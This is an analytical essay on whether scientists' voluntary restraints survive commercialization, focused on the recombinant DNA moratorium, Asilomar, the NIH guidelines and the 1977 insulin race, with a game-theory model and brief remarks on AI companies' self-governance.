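# Whether Scientists' Self-Restraint Survives Commercialization: Recombinant DNA, the Internet, Genetic Testing and AI

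## What is scientific self-restraint, and why might commerce undo it?

Scientific self-restraint is a limit that researchers place on their own work, or on its use, before any law requires it. It can be a moratorium (an agreed pause on a defined kind of work), a laboratory procedure, a refusal to offer a test to children, or a decision to leave some capability out of a design. Compliance is voluntary in that no authority can enforce the limit.

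Commercialization is the stage when companies, patents, investors and paying customers enter a field. It changes who does the work and what they lose by waiting. Biologists, network engineers and geneticists had set limits on their own work before their fields commercialized, and AI is going through this stage now.

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different sources, usually to copy them inside a living cell. In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg held off on experiments with it because he could not be certain that his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In July 1974 Berg and colleagues published a letter calling for a moratorium on two kinds of experiment. The Asilomar conference of February 1975 replaced the pause with safety rules, and in 1976 the US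 National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that bound only institutions taking federal money. By then the biochemist Herbert Boyer, who had signed the letter, had founded the company Genentech with the investor Robert Swanson. According to a 1981 book quoted in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, the field went from moratorium to "worldwide boom industry" in almost eight years.

Internet standards are the technical rules that let separate networks exchange data. Engineers published the core ones in 1974, and they still develop these voluntary standards in open documents called Requests for Comments, through groups such as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, dates the handover to private business to 1995, when the US government stopped funding the network's backbone. The engineers showed restraint through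 their designs and customs. For example, their software sends data more slowly when the network is crowded, and the IETF once refused to alter protocols to ease government access to communications.

Genetic tests detect DNA variants linked to disease. In the 1980s geneticists developed a test that showed whether healthy people were likely to develop Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder. They offered it with counselling and generally refused to test children. Two decades later companies began selling direct-to-consumer tests, which people buy without going through their own doctor.

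### Two strengths of the claim

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley sat on OpenAI's board until shortly after it tried and failed to remove the company's chief executive in November 2023. In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, Toner and McCauley (2024) concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", which allows that it sometimes might. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that corporate governance tools "have failed, and will continue to fail" to keep companies like OpenAI and Anthropic to their social missions, although it softens this to "likely" a few lines later.

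Some claim that commerce always erodes scientists' caution, others only that it tends to. A single lasting restraint would refute the stronger claim, provided that companies entered the field, gave something up by keeping the limit, and still kept it for years. Recombinant DNA is the obvious candidate, and would refute the claim if *Self-Regulation of Science* is right to credit researchers with four decades of successful self-regulation there.

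A single counterexample does not refute the claim that commerce tends to undo scientists' self-restraint. Testing that claim requires comparing how often restraints fail once money arrives with how often they fail without it. Three or four famous fields are not enough to establish those rates, but they can show under which conditions a restraint held, which is more useful to anyone trying to design one.

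The comparison matters because restraints also collapse where nobody is selling anything. Time's *Doomsday*, reporting on the recombinant DNA moratorium in the 1970s, found no precedent for such self-policing since 1939, when a few physicists tried to keep atomic data from Germany. According to Maurer's *Self-Governance in Science*, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard asked laboratories in New York, Paris and elsewhere to delay publishing their measurements of how many neutrons a splitting uranium atom releases, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible. Frédéric Joliot in Paris thought a bomb remote and disliked secrecy, but above all he feared that others would publish if he did not. He published on April 22, 1939, and the Columbia University group in New York followed. The two papers helped persuade the British and German governments to start secret atomic programmes. The only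 person with a commercial interest was Szilard, who argued for restraint even though he had taken out a patent that some colleagues thought tainted him.

A year later the embargo worked. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of the National Academy of Sciences before printing them. Nearly all nuclear physics papers went through one journal, *Physical Review*, so its editors were a chokepoint, meaning a gatekeeper whom everyone must pass and who can refuse them. By then France had fallen, which surely helped. Still, much the same physicists had appealed to their colleagues without success before the editors joined in.

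### Five things that can happen to a restraint

A voluntary limit can have any of five outcomes, and each requires different evidence. "It lasted" and "it failed" are too coarse to describe the histories that follow.

| Outcome | What happened | What one would need to find |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | People in the field still follow the limit | Compliance in practice, beyond a rule that survives on paper |
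| Revised | They loosened it on new evidence | Findings about the danger itself, made before the loosening |
| Bypassed | They moved the work outside its reach | The same goal, pursued by a route the rule does not cover |
| Eroded | They abandoned it without new evidence | Breach or repeal while knowledge of the danger stood still |
| Made binding | A government or a contract turned it into an obligation | A statute, local ordinance, licence or contract clause with a penalty behind it |

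Only "eroded" clearly supports the claim that commerce undoes caution. "Bypassed" supports it if the new route avoids the rule but not the danger, since the effect is then the same as erosion. If the route avoids both, little is lost. "Made binding" is awkward for both sides because the caution survives but is no longer voluntary, though Toner and McCauley, who want regulation, would presumably be content with it. One restraint can also have different outcomes in different places, or several in turn.

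Rules made under uncertainty ought to change when the uncertainty shrinks, so the loosening of a rule doesn't by itself show that money loosened it. A National Academies volume quotes a scientist named Rich as saying that between 100,000 and a million recombinant DNA experiments had been done worldwide "without, as one scientist has said, a sniffle". On that account, the reassessment of risk drove successive revisions of the NIH rules. The historian Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, places more weight on politics, arguing that campaigns for deregulation and for private ownership of the technique contributed to the same relaxation. Both explanations can be true.

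Three details help to distinguish revising a rule from eroding it. The first is timing, since evidence that appeared after the decision cannot have caused it. The second is scope, since a finding about one class of experiment justifies relaxing the rule only for that class. The third is who produced the evidence and whether people without a stake accepted it. None of these is decisive. Companies can fund sound safety research, and an academic who holds no shares may still badly want to get on with an experiment. A rule can also be too strict, and scientists are not acting more responsibly if they keep an expensive precaution against a danger that proved imaginary.

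### How commerce can wear a restraint down

Joliot's fear of being beaten gets worse when the competition is for a market. An academic who comes second loses credit, but a company that comes second to a patent can lose the right to sell what it made, and its investors may not fund another attempt. Following safety rules takes time, since a company may have to build a special laboratory or wait for an approval, and each week of delay raises its risk of losing the race.

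Money also changes the people who made the promise. Boyer and the Stanford geneticist Stanley Cohen both signed the 1974 letter. That November, Yi recounts, Stanford applied for a patent on their gene-cloning method, and colleagues wondered how the university could tell other scientists to go slow while seeking a patent itself. Cohen replied that he would not profit personally. That may be true, but when scientists have a financial stake, it is hard for anyone, including them, to tell whether that stake is why they changed their minds.

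Shareholders who sincerely care about a company's commitments can still sell to a bidder who will abandon them. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call this process "amoral drift", and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* sets out their reasoning. Suppose a listed company spends money to run cleanly, and a bidder who plans to end the practice offers shareholders a good price. Each shareholder may dislike the plan, but one small holding will not decide the outcome, so each feels little responsibility and accepts. Boards foresee this and drop the practice themselves to keep control. The paper adds that in AI companies the pressure comes less from ordinary shareholders than from staff and suppliers with a stake in future profits. It points to OpenAI, where employees threatened to leave together for Microsoft after the board fired Sam Altman, and most of the directors who had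 fired him soon left.

A promise among a hundred or so scientists also does not bind people who never agreed to it, including firms that did not exist when it was made. Federal grants gave the NIH influence over universities, but not over privately funded companies. Even where an industry writes its own code, Nash observes, firms can enjoy many of a trade association's benefits, such as lobbying, without joining. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, identifies two problems besides this free riding. Under adverse selection, the firms most eager to sign a code may be those with the most to hide. Under moral hazard, a firm has less reason to keep meeting the code's standards once it has gained the credential of membership.

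Trade secrecy makes violations harder to catch. Academics publish their methods, so a breach can surface in a journal or in gossip between laboratories, but a company has lawful reasons to disclose nothing. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from seeing the accident reports and test results they would need to judge whether a rule should be loosened. Maurer reports an analysis by the economist Carl Shapiro of firms whose customers pay a premium for high standards. Since compliance is expensive, a firm that only pretends to comply earns more until somebody finds out. Honesty is more profitable if customers watch so closely that cheating earns nothing, or if the future premium is worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

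### How commerce can hold a restraint up

The same companies bring assets, customers and creditors, all of which can push them towards caution. Liability was the earliest of these pressures. One of the four non-scientists at the 1975 conference recalls in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that their task was to make the scientists aware how severe the sanctions would be if an engineered organism escaped and did harm. A company has more to lose in court than a graduate student. But a court can take only what the company has, so liability deters less when the firm is small or the potential disaster is very large.

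Firms in an industry share a reputation. Nash finds that trade associations write environmental codes when citizens and governments consider an industry inherently unsafe or untrustworthy. The chemical industry adopted its code, Responsible Care, after a deadly accident in 1984 and the public hostility that followed. Lenox points out that one firm's failure often hurts the whole industry. Every firm therefore wants the others to be careful, but it is less clear whether each wants to be careful itself, since it gets only part of the benefit.

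Lenders and buyers can enforce restraint where appeals to conscience cannot, because they can refuse to do business with a firm. Maurer's example is fire insurance in the late nineteenth century. Insurers could not tell which factory owners took precautions, so they drafted fire codes and sent inspectors, and this work led to the testing body Underwriters Laboratories. Its certificate was formally optional, but companies without one regularly lost market share. Decades later, government copied its standards into law. Something similar happened in biotechnology. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) found that in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the financiers and landlords of biotechnology firms asked the city's biohazards committee for proof that a firm had passed local review.

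Private enforcement can violate antitrust law. In the 1930s the Fashion Originators' Guild of America, whose members made 60 percent of the quality women's clothing sold in the country, stopped supplying retailers it judged unethical. At least 12,000 retailers cooperated, though more than half protested that they had no choice. The guild audited shops and held trials until the Supreme Court struck the scheme down. Competitors who want to police one another's safety promises are subject to the same law.

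Finally, firms govern themselves because they fear the state will legislate if they don't, which scholars call the "shadow of hierarchy". According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, effective programmes discipline members through pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation, and often have third parties check compliance. The fear need not be accurate, and Maurer notes that promoters of private standards often exaggerated the threat for their own purposes.

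### Two firms and one rule

To see how these forces combine, suppose two firms work under a voluntary safety rule. If both keep it, each earns 10. If both break it, each earns 7, perhaps because an accident frightens customers away from the whole industry. If only one breaks it, that firm gets to market first and earns 14, while the other earns 6. In each cell below, firm A's earnings come first.

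| | B keeps the rule | B breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the rule | 10, 10 | 6, 14 |
| A breaks the rule | 14, 6 | 7, 7 |

If firm B keeps the rule, firm A earns 14 by breaking it and 10 by keeping it. If B breaks the rule, A earns 7 by breaking it and 6 by keeping it. A therefore earns more by breaking the rule whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both break it and earn 7 each, when they could have earned 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither firm is reckless and each would prefer that both kept the rule.

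The expected penalty for breaking the rule is the chance of discovery multiplied by the loss if discovered. Without a penalty, a firm gains 4 by breaking the rule alone (14 against 10) and 1 by breaking it when the other firm does too (7 against 6). If the expected penalty is above 4, each firm does better by keeping the rule, whatever the other does. If it is 2, a firm still gains by breaking the rule alone (12 against 10), but if both break it, each gets 5, less than the 6 a firm would get by keeping the rule while the other breaks it. The stable result is then that one firm keeps the rule and the other breaks it.

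If the chance of discovery is one in ten, the loss on discovery must exceed 40 to deter rule-breaking. If secrecy halves that chance, the loss must exceed 80. A start-up worth 30 in total can lose at most 30, so at one in ten its expected loss is at most 3, and a lawsuit alone will not deter it. A lender who refuses to fund rule-breakers might, because the lender can check before lending.

Repeated competition can take the place of a penalty. Suppose the firms compete year after year, each can see what the other does, and each will respond to a breach by breaking the rule permanently. A firm that breaks the rule then earns 14 in the first year and 7 a year afterwards, while keeping it earns 10 every year. If a firm values next year's earnings at a fraction *d* of this year's, keeping the rule is worth 10/(1 − *d*) and breaking it is worth 14 + 7*d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping it is at least as good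 when *d* is 4/7 (about 0.57) or more. Most established companies value next year's earnings more highly than that, but a firm with a few months' cash may not. In a race where a lone breaker captures most of the market and earns 30, *d* must reach about 0.87, and the penalty that makes keeping the rule safe rises from 4 to 20.

This argument holds only if the firms themselves are better off when both keep the rule. With one number changed, two firms that both break the rule would earn 12 each, because the harm falls on strangers who never trace it to a product. Both firms would then prefer to have no rule, and neither patience nor watching each other would preserve it. Only an outside penalty could, and it must exceed 6 to make keeping the rule the better choice whatever the rival does.

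## Did the recombinant DNA rules hold during the race to make insulin?

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She described the plan that June on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. One of the instructors, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria could spread a cancer-causing gene among people and telephoned Berg to object. Pollack and Cobb (2022), in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*, add that Pollack and a colleague also drafted a warning letter to *Science* and *Nature* but never sent it.

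Berg at first saw no real danger. Mertz gave up the experiment anyway, partly because she doubted that scientists should be developing genetic engineering at all. Berg asked other colleagues and shelved this line of work that winter. In 1972 Mertz and Ronald Davis found that the enzyme EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends when it cuts DNA, which makes two pieces easy to join. She used the enzyme to join SV40 DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. When she reported this in August, someone asked whether she had put the hybrid into *E. coli*, but she had sterilized it instead.

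Berg's laboratory lost its lead by holding back. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, this left an opening for Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who joined bacterial plasmids and in March 1973 got *E. coli* to copy the result. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, then brought them frog DNA, which he thought unlikely to raise safety fears, and by October bacteria were copying that too. Berg heard about the frog experiment only after it had worked, and was upset. No company had any part in this. Berg's colleagues had bypassed a limit he had set for himself, and because they used no tumour virus, they also avoided the danger that had worried Pollack. Their plasmids carried resistance to antibiotics, however, which raised a new worry.

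### The moratorium

Boyer described the work at a conference in June 1973. Scientists there were alarmed and asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during the later controversy, writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that Berg's committee met for a single day in April 1974. One member, Norton Zinder, said that if they had any guts they would "tell people not to do these experiments".

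In the letter that followed in July, Berg and his co-signatories asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment:

- giving bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that their strain did not already have
- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA

Scientists were asked only to weigh carefully any experiments that joined ordinary animal DNA to plasmids, so the moratorium never covered the insulin gene.

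On the evidence, scientists obeyed the moratorium. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan wrote that he knew of no violation. Some scientists gave up work already under way. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, for example, sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum promising to stop his current experiments. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so an undiscovered breach is possible, but few groups could do this work and they followed one another's results closely.

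The pause was a weak test of whether caution survives commerce, though, because it lasted only seven months and no company was yet in a position to profit from breaking it. Cook-Deegan compares it to racing drivers holding their positions "for a few laps under the caution flag", which is much easier than accepting a permanent speed limit. Even so, some people suspected a competitive motive. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* quotes an interview in which the Swiss molecular biologist Charles Weissmann recalled a colleague's suspicion that the Americans had obtained interesting results and were using the moratorium to keep others out.

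### What Asilomar settled and what it left out

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, on the California coast, from February 24 to 27, 1975. Working groups proposed sorting experiments by hazard and setting a level of containment for each class. The British biologist Sydney Brenner argued for adding biological containment, which meant using host organisms and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

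On the second day James Watson, who had helped to launch the moratorium, called for ending it without the restrictions that one group had proposed. Maxine Singer of the NIH immediately asked him what had changed in six months. Her question is the right test of whether scientists are revising their rules or eroding them, and little had changed. In the final vote only four or five people opposed the organizers' statement, including Watson, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and Cohen, who protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording. Of those three, only Cohen was named on a patent application, so financial interest does not explain the opposition very well.

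David Baltimore, who opened the meeting, excluded military uses and the genetic engineering of human beings from discussion. The organizers also considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the control of research, but did not. The meeting left out commerce too, and one participant later complained that it had done little or nothing about what "big-business-driven biotechnology" would do to universities and society.

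Stanford had already applied for a patent. Niels Reimers, who managed the university's technology licensing, had read a newspaper article in May 1974 about the frog experiment and its promise for making medicines. Cohen formally disclosed the invention to Reimers's office in June. The university filed in November because American law gave inventors one year after publication to apply, and Cohen and Boyer had published their first paper in November 1973. The moratorium did not forbid patents, and nothing suggests that Stanford chose the date with Asilomar in mind.

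Berg certainly knew about the patent application by January 1975, when Morrow wrote to ask him why Stanford had not listed Morrow as an inventor and to insist that the patent should not restrain other scientists. In February, Stanford's biochemists and licensing staff met in Berg's office and discussed whether to abandon the application. Yi reports that Berg worried publicity about the patent could derail the discussion of safety. Most participants therefore arrived at Asilomar without knowing about the application. Robert Helling, who had written one of the key papers with Cohen and Boyer, asked Cohen about it there, but Cohen refused to discuss it.

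Berg's worry was reasonable, since a quarrel over ownership might well have taken up the whole three-and-a-half-day meeting. But because the meeting avoided the subject, the scientists wrote rules for academics on public grants just as some of them were acquiring a commercial interest in the work. On March 31, 1975, the patent office allowed most of the claims to the method. A year later Boyer and Robert Swanson founded Genentech, which received $100,000 from a venture capital firm and spent it on insulin work in Boyer's university laboratory.

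### From P1 to P4

The NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules within about a day of the vote. The full NIH Guidelines followed on June 23, 1976, and set four levels of physical containment. P1 required ordinary good practice at an open bench. P2 added restricted entry and safety cabinets for procedures that produce droplets. P3 required air to flow inward so that nothing drifted out. P4 required a sealed facility with airlocks, showers and closed cabinets, and very few such facilities existed.

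The guidelines also limited which plasmids scientists could use to carry foreign DNA into bacteria. The RAC recommended approval of a plasmid, and the NIH director then had to certify it. In January 1977 only two plasmids were certified for work with mammalian DNA.

Unlike the voluntary moratorium, these rules were binding on university scientists, because the NIH could withhold their grants. Charles Thomas, a Harvard biologist who had sat on the committee that developed the guidelines, thought the dangers were "imaginary" but followed the rules. When an environmental group discovered that the NIH had no formal agreement on file for his work, the agency suspended his recombinant DNA grants for five months before clearing him.

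### Three teams and one hormone

Insulin was an obvious target because diabetics depended on animal insulin, which often caused allergic reactions, and a bacterium carrying the human gene might make the human hormone. Three teams were competing to produce it: Howard Goodman and William Rutter's at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), Walter Gilbert's at Harvard, and Boyer's for Genentech. The rules required a P4 laboratory for cloning natural human insulin DNA but not for rat DNA, so the academic teams began with rat DNA.

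Everybody wanted the plasmid pBR322, which two researchers in Boyer's laboratory had designed. It made cloning much easier, and its designers expected it to pass less readily from one bacterium to another. In mid-January 1977 the RAC provisionally approved it. Boyer telephoned the news to his laboratory from a meeting in Miami, and a colleague there telephoned Axel Ullrich, a German postdoctoral researcher in Goodman's group. Ullrich had been in the country for six months and apparently did not know that the plasmid still needed certification. He told Rutter that he meant to use it, and Rutter agreed without checking. Another postdoctoral researcher, Peter Seeburg, made the same mistake with the gene for rat growth hormone.

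All sides in the later lawsuit accepted that the breach was an accident at that point, but what followed was different. Most of the dates below come from the findings of Hugh Dillin, the judge in a 1995 patent trial between the University of California and the drug company Eli Lilly, as reprinted by Cook-Deegan.

| 1977 | In the laboratory | With companies |
|---|---|---|
| January 16 | Ullrich starts cloning with pBR322 | |
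| February 4 | Staff learn that the NIH has not certified pBR322; they make no new clones but keep studying the old ones | |
| March 1–2 | An NIH official tells Goodman the same; Ullrich confirms that he has the rat insulin gene | |
| March 9 | | Goodman tells Lilly that he has a rat clone but will not say how |
| March 12 | | Genentech offers Goodman shares, consulting work and money for salaries and equipment |
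| March 15 | | Goodman tells Genentech about the problem with the plasmid; his notes include "Lay low" |
| March 19 | Ullrich destroys the bacteria but keeps purified DNA from them | |
| March 22–25 | Rutter and Goodman exchange registered letters recording a decision to keep the DNA | |
| April 23 | Cloning begins with pMB9, a plasmid that the NIH had certified five days before | |
| May 9 | Rutter submits an article to *Science* that gives pMB9 as the plasmid | |

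Rutter and Goodman later testified that they had destroyed the DNA after all. Dillin did not believe them. He also concluded that the sequences in the *Science* article came from the forbidden experiments, because the supposedly new fragments started and stopped at the same points as the old ones. His main expert on this point was Gilbert, whose testimony should be treated with some caution because he had been UCSF's rival. But Ullrich and one of the university's own experts agreed that one of the matches was very unlikely to be chance.

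The university's biosafety committee investigated at the time and found "no satisfactory explanation" for the work that continued after February 4. Ullrich could not explain it at the trial either. The US District Court for the Southern District of Indiana's *Transcript of Proceedings at Trial* (1995) records his testimony that he did not recall learning about the plasmid's status on that date. Asked whether Goodman and Rutter had instructed him to keep working with the DNA, he rejected the word "instructed" and said there had probably been an agreement among several people.

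By the definitions used here, the restraint eroded in this laboratory. Evidence available by May 1977 showed that pBR322 in weakened bacteria was among the safest combinations available, and the NIH certified the plasmid on July 7. That was a proper revision, but the UCSF researchers had not waited for the evidence. No one has since identified any extra danger to anyone from their work, but it damaged the system of trust because the biosafety committee did not learn the details until the autumn.

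The penalty did not work either. Rutter had told the NIH's deputy director, DeWitt Stetten, about the breach in March, in a phone call meant "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". The public found out on September 30, when the reporter Nicholas Wade published the story in *Science*. The university and the NIH investigated and took no further action, so the laboratory that had broken the guidelines suffered less than Thomas, who had only lacked a document.

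Gilbert's team kept the rules, though this made its work harder. It worked in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council had imposed its own moratorium and lifted it only in early 1977. To meet the P4 requirement, the team went to a laboratory in Britain, where, according to Yi, it managed to clone only rat genes.

Genentech bypassed the strictest rules. Boyer did not want to work in a P4 facility, so early in 1977 he arranged for Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles, to build an insulin gene from chemicals. This was feasible because insulin is small. Its two chains have 21 and 30 amino acids, each specified by three letters of DNA, so the essential message is 153 letters long. The team first tried the method on a smaller hormone, somatostatin, and announced success in December 1977. In September 1978 it had bacteria making human insulin, and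 Lilly signed a contract.

The synthetic route mostly avoided the danger as well as the rule. Regulators mainly feared that scientists using natural DNA would insert fragments with unknown contents, which might include a dormant tumour virus. Chemists who assemble a gene letter by letter know exactly what is in it. But this removed only some of the hazards that scientists had raised, eleven of which Peterson (2010) lists in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*. One was that DNA for an animal protein such as insulin, once cloned in *E. coli*, might get into people or animals and provoke an immune attack on both the intruder and their natural *E. coli*, which would seriously weaken them. A synthetic insulin gene codes for the same protein as a natural one, so that worry remained. No such harm followed, but Genentech chose the synthetic route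 before anyone could be sure that none would.

### Academic rivalry or money?

The dates rule out the simplest commercial explanation of the UCSF breach. Ullrich started using the plasmid because of a misunderstanding, and the court's findings show no approach by Goodman to a company until March 9, after his lab had cloned the gene. In February, Goodman's researchers kept working with clones they knew were irregular, and at that stage they stood to win credit for cloning the first mammalian gene. Goodman was on sabbatical in Japan when they learned of the problem with the plasmid.

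This kind of rivalry was intense. Researchers worked day and night near the end of a project, while the RAC met once a quarter. Janet Hopson, a writer who spent 95 days in Boyer's laboratory, wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". The fission physicists of 1939 had shown that fear of being second could defeat a voluntary limit even when no product was in sight.

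Goodman's handwritten notes show a commercial motive from March 9 onwards. He told Lilly that he wanted money for the laboratory and consulting work, and in his notes for March 15 he wrote about the unapproved plasmid alongside the patent he could not yet apply for. Dillin found that commercial interests drove the continued use of the results, and that Rutter had not been candid when he told a Senate subcommittee in November 1977 that such interests had not spurred the experiments. David Martin, who had chaired the biosafety committee, complained in *Science* that "capitalism sticking its nose into the lab has tainted interpersonal relations".

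Two things complicate the judge's finding. Scientists who cared only about being first would also have wanted to keep their data. The people involved also had a political reason for silence, because Congress was considering bills to regulate the research, and Cook-Deegan thinks news of a breach that spring might have brought stricter legislation. That would have hurt every laboratory in the field, including those with nothing to sell. Still, Goodman wrote his notes at the time and for his own use, which makes them better evidence than later recollections. Most likely, rivalry led the researchers to break the rule in February, and money gave them a further reason in March to hide the breach and keep its results.

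Neither motive is a sufficient explanation by itself, because Gilbert's team was in a similar race. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists were questioning UCSF's surprising speed, when a Harvard group was taking considerably longer over similar experiments. One plausible difference is that the city council, the press and hostile colleagues were watching the work in Cambridge. Comparing two laboratories cannot prove that this scrutiny made the difference, and UCSF's researchers were also tempted by having pBR322 down the hall.

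### Did the rules decide the winner?

Yi argues that the rules helped decide the race, and that without Asilomar the outcome might have been different. The rules led Gilbert to work abroad, the breach raised doubts about UCSF's right to patent its clones, and Genentech won with a method Boyer had adopted to avoid regulatory hurdles. Riggs later said that the recombinant DNA controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan".

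The P4 requirement is the most convincing part of this argument, because Boyer had known since the summer of 1976 that natural human DNA needed P4. Yi also suggests that Boyer had seen breaches derail other projects, but Boyer approached Riggs and Itakura in February 1977, before Ullrich destroyed anything and seven months before the story broke. At most he could have heard that month that colleagues were in trouble over his laboratory's plasmid.

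The university did not lose its patent over the breach, either. Dillin had ruled the patent unenforceable because the university had hidden which plasmid it used. The Federal Circuit reversed him in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company* (1997), reasoning that a patent examiner would not have cared whether the inventors had followed the NIH's guidelines. It struck down the claims at issue because the university had claimed the insulin DNA of vertebrates in general, including humans, but had described only the rat's. Under the guidelines, scientists could clone rat DNA, but not human DNA, without a P4 laboratory, so obeying that rule may have hurt the university more than breaking the rule on plasmids did. The university did not apply for a patent based on the human sequence until September 1979, a year after Genentech's bacteria had made insulin.

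Synthetic genes might have won the insulin race even without the rules. A chemist can design one to work in bacteria, which is what a manufacturer needs. But academic biologists wanted to learn how the natural gene is built and controlled, and a synthetic gene reveals little about that. A case study of the race in *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) adds that university researchers had to weigh a commercial project against training students and answering general questions, while firms did not. Genentech therefore gave up little by switching to a method that the strictest rules did not cover. Goodman and Gilbert would have given up much of what they were looking for, so the rules, which academic biologists had requested, restricted that group the most.

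## Why did biotechnology companies follow rules that did not bind them?

A university that took NIH grants for recombinant DNA research had to apply the guidelines to all such research on its premises, including projects with other funding. Companies without grants could ignore them, even though companies were the ones planning to grow engineered bacteria in tanks rather than flasks.

NIH officials saw this gap from the start. On June 2, 1976, three weeks before he issued the guidelines, Fredrickson met about 30 representatives of industry. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), a study for Congress, it became clear at the meeting that some companies were already doing recombinant DNA research. The representatives hesitated to promise to follow the rules, mainly because they feared for their trade secrets.

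### Why Congress passed no law

That July, Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits urged President Gerald Ford to extend the guidelines to all recombinant DNA research. Ford set up a committee of federal agencies, which concluded in March 1977 that existing laws would not cover all of this research and that Congress should pass a new one. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills in 1977, and more than 100 witnesses testified at the hearings, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983). The proposals ranged from licensing laboratories to banning the research completely until its risks had been assessed. Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982) reports that one bill in each house got through its full committee, but neither reached a floor vote.

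The most visible opponents were academics. In February 1977 the NIH invited leading scientists to read passages from the proposed bills, which included heavy penalties. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson recalls that their indifference soon disappeared and that scientific organizations appealed strongly to Congress. They also circulated reports, some still in draft, suggesting that the research was less dangerous than people had thought.

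Harvard would accept a federal law only if it overrode stricter local rules, because the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had halted some of the university's research for months. Chira reported in *Red Tape and DNA* (1978) that Harvard and two other universities had formed a group called Friends of DNA, which hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. One senior congressman asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement bill. Kennedy, who sponsored the main Senate bill, wanted to let towns set stricter rules than the federal ones, and by June 1978 he was reportedly losing interest. That month he and five other senators told Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, that Congress would probably not pass a law and asked him to use the powers he already had.

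Companies also wanted to avoid a statute, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, but universities did much of the visible lobbying. *Pathogen Security* (2015) credits scientists with avoiding restrictive legislation by acting early. Their early action helped because it let Congress see a working set of rules, but more than a year of lobbying also helped. Members of the profession that had proposed the rules thus helped keep them voluntary for industry.

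Lawyers in Califano's department advised him that he might exceed his authority by applying a law against communicable diseases to the research. In December 1978 he instead asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to demand proof of compliance from any firm seeking approval for a product made with recombinant DNA. Several commenters questioned whether the FDA had that power. Fredrickson and the head of the FDA then drafted a voluntary procedure for companies.

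### The scheme of January 1980

The NIH added this procedure to its guidelines in January 1980 as Part VI, "Voluntary Compliance". A participating company set up a biosafety committee like a university's, with some outside members, and the NIH checked that the membership met its requirements. The company could then register its experiments and ask the NIH to interpret the rules or certify new host organisms. Fifty-one companies had registered their committees by 1983.

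Trade secrets needed special treatment because federal agencies must release many of their records to anyone who asks. Before formally submitting its papers, a company could show them to a government information officer, who judged whether the law would protect them from release and returned them if it would not. This reassured companies, but it also let them withhold facts relevant to safety even when the government disagreed that those facts were secret. The RAC discussed company applications in closed session, and some members who objected to secrecy stayed away, so the committee lost part of its expertise.

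The most important rule for companies was a limit on volume. Since 1976 the guidelines had barred scientists from growing more than 10 litres of an engineered culture at a time. That was enough for most academic research, but a pilot plant needed at least ten times as much, and commercial production took thousands of litres. The NIH could grant an exception if it decided that researchers had "rigorously characterized" the DNA and shown that it contained no harmful sequences.

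Companies applied for these exceptions although nobody could require them to. The RAC began reviewing their applications in September 1979, and the NIH eventually approved large-scale production of insulin, growth hormone, somatostatin and interferon. Some early approvals, for cultures of up to 750 litres, required companies to let NIH observers inspect their facilities, and the observers made at least one visit.

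Oversight after approval was limited, however. From September 1980, applicants had to name the containment level they would use but did not have to describe their equipment. The company's own biosafety committee decided whether the plant met the standard, and RAC members could visit only to gather information. The RAC had no expert on industrial fermentation until January 1981. The NIH could not penalize a company that broke the rules.

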